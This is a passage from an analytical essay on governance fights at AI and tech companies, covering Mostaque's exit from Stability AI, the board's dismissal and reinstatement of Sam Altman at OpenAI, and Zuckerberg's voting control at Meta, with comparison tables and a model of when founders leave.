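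Mostaque also gave Mathews and Garfinkle a more ordinary reason for resigning. "Nobody tells you how hard it is to be a CEO," he wrote, adding that others were better at expanding a business. He had been thinking about leaving for a month. He would not discuss the investors' campaign against him.

### Whether pressure caused it

There is strong evidence that investors wanted Mostaque out. Bloomberg learned of Coatue's letter from several people, and Fortune confirmed it independently. The evidence that their pressure made him leave is weaker. He had resisted Viswanath's view for more than a year and the letter for five months, and neither firm had a board seat by the time he resigned.

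Forbes made the most direct claim. According to The Decoder's summary, it reported that Mostaque stepped down only after his backers united against him. The summary does not describe what they did or threatened to do. More than two years later, The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* repeated a report that the board had "pushed out" Mostaque. The other directors may well have urged him to go, but they could hardly have forced him out, since he could have replaced them.

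Lack of money explains Mostaque's resignation better than a boardroom revolt does. He had enough shares to win votes, but he could not raise the cash that Stability AI needed for computing, much as Neumann could not supply the cash that WeWork needed. Intel and the server maker Supermicro invested in late 2023, but the funds that Stability AI approached about a large new round while he was in charge all declined. Coatue and Lightspeed both invested again within about three months of his resignation, which suggests that they had been unwilling to finance the company under him. There is no report that they made his departure a condition, so this is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

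His stated interest in decentralised AI may also have been sincere. Openly released models had been central to his pitch from the start, and he could have wanted to work on something else while also being worn out by a failing company. But this interest explains the timing of his resignation less well than the company's troubles do, because he could have pursued the same goal at Stability AI if it had been able to raise money.

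### The June 2024 refinancing

The interim chief executives started by cutting costs. Less than a month after Mostaque left, the company told its "non-essential" British staff that they would lose their jobs. One of Sifted's sources said this meant most of the British team.

On 25 June Stability AI (2024) announced new investment and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman. The investors included Coatue, Lightspeed, the venture firm Greycroft and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Together they put in about $80 million, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024). Coatue returned to the board, represented by its chief operating officer, Colin Bryant.

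Suppliers conceded more, agreeing to forgive over $100 million that the company owed them and to release it from $300 million in future spending commitments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024). Complete Music Update (2024) cites similar figures from The Information and says that the suppliers included cloud providers. The suppliers presumably expected to recover little if Stability AI went bankrupt. The Information also reported that the new funding would probably shrink the stakes of some earlier investors.

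Mostaque was still the registered controller when this happened, so he must have gone along with the refinancing or already handed over his votes, as he had said he would. Endole's records show that an American company, Stability AI, Inc., replaced him as controller on 28 October 2024. Bloomberg reported this as Mostaque giving up his controlling shares. He may have exchanged some or all of them for shares in the new parent company, but the British records do not show who owns that company.

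In December 2024 Akkaraju said the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*), but the accounts for that year show £65.2 million of liabilities against £23.5 million of assets. Liabilities can include money owed to a parent company or payments received in advance, so Akkaraju may have meant only that the company had no outside loans. Revenue was £43.9 million and cash had risen to £19.1 million, so the company was far healthier than when Mostaque left.

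In August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced a further round of $76 million, with the music companies of Universal, Warner and Sony among the investors. Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, joined the board.

### Whether safety was among the complaints

The investors reportedly complained about Mostaque's management, the company's cash, executive pay and the loss of senior staff. Neither Bloomberg's nor Fortune's account of Coatue's letter mentions model safety. Coatue may have raised it in private or in parts of the letter the reporters left out, but there is no sign that safety was a reason for the campaign.

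People outside the company were already worried about misuse. Bergen and Metz noted that users had made convincing fake pictures of Pope Francis and of Donald Trump running from FBI agents. A company that releases a model openly has much less control over how it is used than one that keeps the model on its own servers. Yet openness was part of what attracted Coatue. In Coatue's first email to Mostaque, a member of its investment team expressed surprise that more AI companies were not truly open-source.

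Open releases also continued after the change of leadership. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for download in June 2024, while the interim chief executives were in charge and the company was still short of money. When Parker became executive chairman later that month, he said he was "committed to the open-source principles that Stability AI was built upon".

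## OpenAI, 2023: investors and staff who restored a chief executive

Kalanick, Neumann and Mostaque all resigned despite having strong formal rights. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the directors held the formal rights, and they too gave way. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, who had no voting control. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board.

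Private messages and sworn testimony from most of the people involved later came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder. He accused OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

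### Who had the right to dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, and capped what they could earn. The caps were high. Microsoft invested $13 billion and had a target return of $92 billion, about seven times as much, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of the company, other investors and staff another 49%, and the nonprofit 2% (Tong, Hu and Godoy, *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*). The nonprofit's board governed the company, and investors had no right to choose its members. The independent directors held no equity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board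 could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

Microsoft did have a formal veto over some decisions, but it didn't help when the board dismissed Altman. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that "major decisions" needed approval from investors who had supplied most of the money, and that Microsoft had supplied 85% of it in 2019. These decisions included mergers, payments to investors and changes to OpenAI's structure, so the veto became valuable in 2025, when a SoftBank-led funding round depended on OpenAI's restructuring.

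Altman's only real protection was having friends on the board. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it became feasible only after several other directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Kalanick's majority on Uber's board had similarly depended on two colleagues.

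### Why the directors dismissed him

In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples.

Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent it to the three independent directors as a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman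 sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Toner and McCauley also complained that the board knew too little about what OpenAI was doing. They had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from posts on Twitter. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the court in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

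After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary published by OpenAI, it concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The full report remained private (OODA Loop, 2024), and Altman had himself proposed Taylor and Summers as directors, so the findings in his favour warrant caution.

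WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety also seems too sharp. In his memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review, apparently of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had heard this only from Murati, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. But directors who think the chief executive is dishonest about safety reviews cannot oversee safety properly, even if they have no objection to any particular model.

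### From dismissal to return

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was fired. Murati had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that night, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few others.

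Fortune (2023) reported that investors were already campaigning for Altman's return by Saturday evening. Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him and his colleagues. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced shortly before midnight that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman.

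By Monday morning, OpenAI's staff were circulating a letter whose signatories threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, counted over 500 signatures from about 700 employees. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that nearly all of the more than 700 employees had signed by that evening. Murati and Sutskever were among the signatories.

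The table separates what each group could do from what it offered or threatened.

| Group | What it could do | What it offered or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hire OpenAI's staff, but not vote on directors or the chief executive | To hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them |
| Staff | Resign | To resign unless the board left and Altman returned |
| Buyers of staff shares | Withdraw before paying | No public threat, but reporters expected the deal to collapse |
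| Earlier venture investors | Refuse further money, back a new company or bring a weak lawsuit | Some took legal advice about suing |

The lawsuit was the weakest of these. Paul Weitzel, a law professor, told Tong and colleagues that investors would have a "weak case", because the law gives companies wide latitude even over decisions that backfire. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, which controlled the company, so investors had little standing to complain. Altman was back a day after these reports, so investors had hardly any time to develop the idea.

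The pending share sale mattered much more. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the $29 billion valuation in an April offer. It was due to end in early December, but the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. SoftBank's tender offer at Uber had rewarded shareholders for accepting a settlement, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose a sale they already expected, and they blamed the board.

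Microsoft's offer then made it much cheaper for employees to leave. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if Microsoft included Sutskever, according to a report in The Information quoted by Siegler. The lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised the next day to match what OpenAI paid. Employees therefore had a good chance of being paid by Microsoft if they left, and would probably miss the share sale if they stayed under the old board.

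Nobody knows how many employees would have resigned. Signing a letter carries little risk, particularly once most colleagues have signed, and the threat worked before they had to carry it out. Money may not have been their main motive, since many had told Altman and Brockman they would resign before Microsoft made any public offer. Sutskever's signature also shows that someone could support Altman's return without trusting him. He testified that he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as quoted by Calcalist. Lightcap's two figures imply that Sutskever's stake was worth about $4 billion, but Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing it.

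The staff revolt may not have been entirely independent of the investors. Shontell wrote that she understood a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or her source, so the evidence is thin, but the venture firms had a strong motive. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had put hundreds of millions of dollars into OpenAI. They might have backed a new company led by Altman, but they could not invest in a team inside Microsoft. Nadella's offer therefore protected Microsoft but threatened to make the other investors' stakes worthless unless the board gave in.

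### Why the directors gave way

A nonprofit board should be hard to pressure in this way because its duty is to a mission, not to shareholders, so it can let the company fail if that serves the mission. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

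Microsoft's offer undermined that position. Toner testified in May 2026 that it "changed the calculus" for the directors on how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, and made the staff's threat to leave much more credible, Luciano-Adams reported. Presumably she meant that the staff now had somewhere to go. At Microsoft they could have continued much the same work, with a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the nonprofit would have had no authority over the company. If the directors had held out, they might have lost OpenAI without slowing the development of AI or making it safer.

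According to Sutskever, the directors spent part of the weekend discussing another way out, a merger in which Anthropic, a rival lab run by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, the other directors were more open to it, and it soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Like Neumann, who could have appointed new directors at WeWork but had no other source of money, OpenAI's directors could appoint new chief executives but had no other source of staff.

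Both interim chief executives the directors appointed turned against them. Murati pushed for Altman's return, and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He said he wanted to stop the staff from joining competitors or starting a new company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). His denial is believable, because the job offer put heavy pressure on the directors even if he didn't intend it to.

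### Choosing the new board

Microsoft had no right to choose directors, but on 21 November Altman asked its executives what they thought of candidates for OpenAI's board. They discussed 14 people, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, GeekWire reported after a court exhibit revealed the names. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella suggested Ursula Burns, whom Kalanick had put on Uber's board in 2017, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

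Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had begun these discussions, and that the board could have ignored him. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman was relying on Microsoft's support when he asked whether it could "live with" the proposed board. Microsoft's informal veto had limits. Its president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway after Nadella asked for his phone number. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem.

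The old directors won some concessions. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board with Taylor and Summers. Altman accepted an investigation and did not regain his seat until March 2024. Taylor pointed out in court that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new one. As at Uber, the side with informal power still needed its opponents' signatures and had to make concessions to get them.

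### Whether better preparation would have saved the board

Many people think the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important outsiders and without letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that they had rushed, and blamed inexperience and poor legal advice. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He had relied heavily on Murati's account, and as far as he knew, nobody had interviewed the other witnesses named in his memo.

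The directors had a reason for secrecy before the firing. Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear", and a call to Microsoft a week earlier might well have reached him. That fear does not explain why the directors said so little afterwards. Nadella said they never gave him a specific reason, and employees made the same complaint in their letter. The directors could also have waited a few weeks, until staff had received the money from the tender offer and had less to lose.

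A fuller explanation might have won over Shear and some of the staff, but it is less likely to have been enough, because Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and both ended up supporting his return. Sutskever still stood by his criticisms in court, but he had come to think that dismissing Altman would destroy OpenAI. To avert that, the directors would have needed Microsoft to agree not to hire the staff, or enough senior people willing to stay. With better preparation, the board might have secured one of these and might then have won, but only with the consent of people who had no formal say in the decision.

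Informal power can therefore defeat a formal check on a chief executive, as well as a founder's formal rights. One case cannot show how often this happens, and OpenAI's investors probably could not have restored the chief executive alone. While the outcome was still uncertain, Minor Myers, another law professor, told Tong and colleagues that employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did. Microsoft's money mattered mainly because it made the employees' threat believable.

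## Meta since 2012: a founder whom shareholders cannot remove

All four chief executives in the earlier cases lost their jobs, though Altman soon got his back. Looking only at these cases would make investors seem stronger than they are. Mark Zuckerberg took Facebook public in 2012, renamed it Meta in 2021 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive, although investors have twice objected strongly to his spending. Meta also develops AI. In a results announcement from Meta (2026), Zuckerberg said the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people".

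### How secure his majority is

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) for its May annual meeting, Zuckerberg held 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares and 0.6 million Class A shares, which gave him 13.5% of the company and 60.8% of the votes. The voting formula gives 60.9% for a founder with 13.5% of the shares and ten votes on each. The actual figure is slightly lower because a few of his shares carry one vote and a few of other people's carry ten.

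His majority is very safe. Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, nearly half as many shares as it has now, to reduce him to 50% of the votes. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, put this at about $700 billion of new equity, citing a company filing. Zuckerberg would also fall to 50% if he sold almost a third of his own shares, which lose their extra votes when he sells them.

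Zuckerberg's share of the votes has also grown, from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026. Meta pays its staff partly in Class A shares, which dilutes his vote, but it has more than offset this by buying back Class A shares. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025. Investors who sold shares back to Meta in effect increased his control over the remaining shareholders.

### What outside shareholders voted for

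Shareholders have repeatedly proposed that Meta move to one vote per share. The sponsor of the latest proposal, the pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar, suggested phasing out the extra votes within about seven years. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 1.31 billion votes for the proposal and 3.65 billion against at the May 2026 meeting, or 26.5% support.

Most of the votes against equal voting were Zuckerberg's. Meta does not report votes by share class, so *Meta AGM Results*, by corpgov, estimates outside support by subtracting his 3.42 billion votes from the votes against. That leaves 1.31 billion votes for equal voting and 0.23 billion against, so about 85% of the votes cast by outside shareholders were in favor.

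The estimate assumes that he voted all his shares against the proposal. This is a safe assumption, because everyone else together had only 2.2 billion votes, too few to account for the 3.65 billion cast against it. The 1.31 billion votes in favour were about 60% of all the votes that outsiders could have cast, so they would be a majority of outside votes even if every outsider who did not vote had been opposed.

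Earlier results were similar. The proposal's supporters put support among outside shareholders at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, and NorthStar put it at 88% in 2025. If turnout had been the same as in 2026, those figures would correspond to about 26% and 27% of all votes.

The same calculation for other proposals at the 2026 meeting gives a more mixed picture of what outside shareholders want.

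| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Total support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85% |
| Report voting results by share class | 20.1% | 65% |
| Report on the risks of Meta's use of data for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Tie executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |

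Most outside shareholders wanted more power but did not support the proposals on AI or child safety, which would have failed even with one vote per share. Shareholders could not have removed Zuckerberg in 2026, but most did not want to, and about 79% of outside votes favoured re-electing him as a director. Glass Lewis (2025), which advises large investors on how to vote, had recommended both equal voting and his re-election the year before.

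Outside shareholders were less happy with some other directors. Holders of roughly 55% of outside votes withheld support from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor. He would have kept his seat even without Zuckerberg's votes, because twelve candidates were running for twelve seats and shareholders could withhold votes but not vote against anyone.

Meta's board opposes publishing vote results by share class because it considers this unnecessary. Supporters argue in a document published by the investor coalition ICCR (2026) that figures on who owns the shares cannot replace figures on how each class voted.

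### The Altimeter letter of 2022

Investors' first big clash with Zuckerberg concerned the metaverse, his plan for virtual worlds that people would enter with headsets. By 24 October 2022, Meta's shares had fallen more than 60% that year (Botros, 2022). That day Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. He wrote that Meta had "drifted into the land of excess", with "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency" (quoted in Fox Business, *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*).

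Gerstner had little formal power. He owned 2 million shares, according to Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%*, which was less than 0.1% of the company. He did not ask Zuckerberg to resign or give up votes. His letter made three requests, two of which appear in Newsio's *Meta shareholder writes critical open letter* (2022). The third, on capital spending, is reported in B&T's *Shareholders Call On Zuckerberg To Cut Investment in Metaverse, Slash Headcount*, whose figure of $8 billion appears to be in Australian dollars, or about US$5 billion. The table compares the three requests with what Meta later announced and reported in its accounts.

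| Altimeter's request | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023; had 22% fewer staff at the end of 2023 than a year earlier |
| Cut annual capital spending by at least $5 billion | Spent $28 billion in 2023, down from $32 billion in 2022 |
| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse | Lost $13.7 billion on its metaverse division in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023 |

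The first layoffs came 16 days after the letter, and Gerstner got most of what he wanted, but his public request may not have been the reason. Zuckerberg had already told staff in September that Meta would freeze hiring and restructure further, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shareholder Urges Job Cuts, Metaverse Spending Reduction*. Advertising was weak, interest rates were rising, and other technology companies that had received no such letter were also cutting jobs.

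Zuckerberg also did not give in straight away. Two days after the letter, Meta forecast higher spending for 2023, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day. If investors changed his mind, the drop in the share price probably did more than the letter. It reduced the value of the shares Meta gives its staff, and it reduced Zuckerberg's own fortune, which had already shrunk by more than $70 billion in the year since he renamed the company.

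The metaverse is the best test, because investors wanted Zuckerberg to abandon his own strategy. He refused. In 2025 Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, accounted for 18% of the company's costs, or about $21 billion, more than four times Altimeter's limit. The division also makes smart glasses, so not all of that was spent on virtual worlds.

### Investors and the AI budget

The second clash was about AI. In October 2025 Meta's market value fell by $214 billion after investors were alarmed by its AI spending, according to NorthStar's statement in the 2026 proxy materials. Meta had made large cuts just after a similar fall in 2022, but this time it spent more. In October 2026 it raised the low end of its forecast for that year's capital spending from $130 billion to $135 billion. It had spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly double the figure a year earlier, according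 to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. There is no public sign that investors' objections led Meta to cancel or shrink any AI project.

Meta could ignore unhappy shareholders mainly because it was so profitable. In 2025 it had $201 billion in revenue and $83.3 billion in operating profit. For most of its time as a public company, it could pay for whatever Zuckerberg wanted to build and still have cash left to buy back shares. A shareholder who disliked the plan could sell, but the buyer would have no more power over Zuckerberg than the seller had. WeWork and Stability AI, by contrast, had needed new money from the people who were unhappy with their founders.

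AI has weakened this protection. Capital spending of $135 billion is far more than Meta's operating profit for 2025, and late that year the company concluded that it needed outside capital. It stopped buying back shares. In the third quarter of 2026 its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, concluded that Meta would have to start raising very large sums that autumn.

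Zuckerberg now needs investors in a way he did not in 2022. On 26 October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, its largest equity sale ever, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*. About $60 billion of it was to come from shares with no voting rights, according to Hoffman (2026) in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*.

### The non-voting shares

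Meta had created these Class C shares only days earlier. It explained in its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) that it could use them to raise capital, pay staff and buy companies without diluting the votes of existing shares. Every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each share they held, and the change would take effect in January 2027.

On 20 October, companies controlled by Zuckerberg, which together held 56.1% of the votes, approved the plan by written consent, so other shareholders had no say. Meta then notified them and said they did not need to do anything.

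Gerut reports that a committee of three independent directors, Tony Xu, Robert Kimmitt and Charles Songhurst, negotiated with Zuckerberg for months and at one point discussed resigning. Zuckerberg wanted to keep his voting control while selling shares to fund his philanthropy and, possibly, to pay a proposed California wealth tax. He had told directors he might leave the state. Xu disclosed that he was a personal friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not affect his judgement.

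Under the agreement, he can sell 20% of his Class C shares freely. He can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of his voting shares. Based on the April share counts, selling the unrestricted 20% would reduce his stake in the company from 13.5% to about 12.1% and leave his number of votes unchanged.

Meta did not need non-voting shares to protect Zuckerberg's voting majority in this fundraising. Selling $95 billion of ordinary Class A shares would have used up less than a seventh of the $700 billion margin. The new class is more useful to him if Meta has to raise several times as much in later years, or if he wants to sell a lot of his own stock at the same time.

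Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop the plan. They allege that it would let him sell billions of dollars of shares while strengthening his control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes them as saying, "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control."

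Investors still have some leverage under the plan, because they can refuse to buy Class C shares or pay so little for them that Meta has to reconsider its budget. But the shares carry no votes, so once investors have paid, they can influence Zuckerberg only by selling the shares or declining to buy more.

### Whether this insulation is a good thing

Meta's board defends the share structure by saying it lets the company "focus on the long term". This is a serious argument, because large technical projects can take a decade to pay off, and a chief executive who could lose his job after one bad year might never start them. Investors also misjudge companies. Those who sold Meta shares on the day of the Altimeter letter missed a gain that had more than quadrupled the share price by 2026. But that gain is weaker evidence for protecting a founder from shareholders than it looks, because Meta had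 made many of the cuts Altimeter wanted before most of the recovery.

The argument against insulating a founder from shareholders is that it protects bad decisions as much as good ones. NorthStar blames the lack of accountability for failures including more than $2 billion in regulatory fines and a $190 million settlement with shareholders over privacy. It is hard to know whether equal votes per share would have prevented any of these. Companies with ordinary share structures also break privacy laws, and Meta's outside shareholders have shown little interest in some proposals meant to reduce harm.

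Nobody could have overruled Zuckerberg if he had been badly wrong. Shareholders could sell their shares to avoid further losses, but selling would not stop a project they objected to. Meta says its independent directors provide "robust independent oversight", but he has enough votes to replace any of them. Even the committee whose members discussed resigning was negotiating over new shares and his right to sell them. It had no mandate to limit how much Meta spent on AI or what it built.

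## What decided whether investors could remove a founder

Voting power alone cannot explain which founders keep their jobs. Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes and has kept his job, but Neumann and Mostaque lost their jobs even though they had majorities too. The table compares the five companies at the time investors, directors or staff were challenging the chief executive.

| | Uber, 2017 | WeWork, 2019 | Stability AI, 2023–24 | OpenAI, 2023 | Meta, 2022–26 |
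|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's formal power | 16% of votes; a board majority only with two allies | Majority of votes | Majority of votes, control of the board | No voting control; one of six board seats | About 61% of votes |
| Runway | 16 months to two years | A few months at most | Weeks | No reported shortage | Paid its own way until 2026 |
| Need for outside money | Eventual | Urgent | Urgent | Large and continuing | None in 2022, large by late 2026 |
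| Investor unity | Five holders with 40% of votes against him; others later defended him | SoftBank, two other investors' directors and a lead bank against him | Two main investors against him; Intel still invested | Main investors for him | Most outside holders want equal votes but also re-elect him |
| Staff | No organised stand | Two senior deputies turned against him | Several senior people left | Nearly all threatened to quit unless he returned | No revolt |
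| Public scandal | Severe | Severe | Moderate | Accusation of dishonesty, few details | Repeated, mostly over privacy |
| Payment for leaving | None reported | None for resigning; a large package a month later for his remaining power | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Outcome | Resigned within hours | Resigned eight days after the IPO was paused | Resigned five months after Coatue's letter | Dismissed, then back within five days | Still in charge |

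Several of these factors explain less than one might expect. A cash shortage is not necessary, because Uber had enough money for well over a year when Kalanick resigned. A shortage also may not force a founder out immediately. Stability AI had about two weeks of cash in October 2023, but Mostaque stayed for another five months by leaving suppliers unpaid and taking money from Intel. Scandal does not explain which founders were removed, since Meta has had many scandals and its founder has stayed. Payment does not explain it either, since SoftBank made its offer to Neumann only after he had resigned as chief executive.

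Agreement among investors mattered only when they had something the founder needed. About 85% of the outside votes cast at Meta's 2026 meeting favoured one vote per share, but the voting structure didn't change. At Uber, five investors were enough to force Kalanick out, although other shareholders took his side weeks later. Coatue and Lightspeed both lost confidence in Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, but money from a new investor helped him ignore them.

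The best explanation is that the people who lost depended on something their opponents could withhold, and had no substitute for it. Neumann and Mostaque needed cash, and OpenAI's directors needed staff. Kalanick needed the support of Camp and Graves, though nobody has established whether he had lost it. Zuckerberg, by contrast, could pay for his plans out of Meta's profits, at least until 2026. This explanation fits all five companies, but with seven factors and five cases, others would fit too.

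### What fighting costs the founder

A founder whom nobody can outvote still has to decide whether staying is worth it. Suppose he owns a fraction *s* of the company, which will be worth *L* if he leaves and *F* if he stays and fights. Somebody may offer him a payment *P* to go. He also puts a value *B* on being in charge, apart from the effect on his shares, because he enjoys the status or wants to carry out his plans. He does better by leaving if

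*s*(*L* − *F*) + *P* > *B*.

Suppose a hypothetical founder owns 15% of a company that will be worth $40 billion if he leaves. If a fight would cut its value to $10 billion, staying costs him 15% of $30 billion, or $4.5 billion. If a fight would cut it only to $36 billion, staying costs him $0.6 billion. If control is worth $1 billion to him, he leaves in the first case and stays in the second, unless someone pays him more than $0.4 billion to go. Without a payment, he leaves only if a fight would destroy more than about $6.7 billion of the company's value, or a sixth of the total.

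A smaller stake makes the founder harder to remove. With 5% of the company, he would let it lose up to $20 billion, half its value, before leaving. Yet if his shares carried 20 votes each and everyone else's carried one, he would still have 51% of the votes. Supervoting shares therefore protect a founder by letting him win votes with a small stake, which also reduces the money he loses by resisting.

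The founder may also doubt that he would win a fight. If his chance of keeping control after one is *p*, the right-hand side of the formula falls to *pB*. At even odds, control that he values at $1 billion counts for only $0.5 billion, so the $0.6 billion loss is enough to make him leave. Opponents can therefore force a founder out by making him unsure of his allies, without doing more damage to the company. This may be what happened to Kalanick in Chicago.

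The values of *L* and *F* that matter are the founder's own estimates. Zuckerberg's fortune shrank by more than $70 billion in the year before the Altimeter letter, and he kept spending. Either he valued control very highly or he expected the share price to recover, as it did. Aran and Pollman note that he has said he would have lost his job "at several points" without his votes.

Personal debts can make a fall in the share price much harder for a founder to ignore. John Foley, the founder of Peloton, held nearly 40% of its votes, and a majority together with two co-founders. He had also pledged about a fifth of his shares as collateral for loans from Goldman Sachs. Those shares had been worth over $300 million, but their price fell to a tenth of its former level within about a year, and the bank repeatedly asked him for more collateral. Meanwhile, the activist hedge fund Blackwells Capital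 could not outvote Foley, so it concentrated on persuading him to resign. He stepped down as chief executive in February 2022. Foley denied that the bank's demands were the main reason, and Blackwells' campaign, Peloton's slow growth and its falling share price also gave him reasons to step down.

Research also suggests that keeping control can make a founder's startup less valuable. Wasserman's *The throne vs. the kingdom* studied 6,130 American startups and found that those whose founders still controlled the board or held the chief executive's job were worth significantly less than those whose founders had given up control. But the comparison does not show what any one founder would gain by leaving, because a startup that attracts a lot of outside money is likely to be worth more, and its founder usually has to give up more power to get the money.

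### Why investors often do nothing

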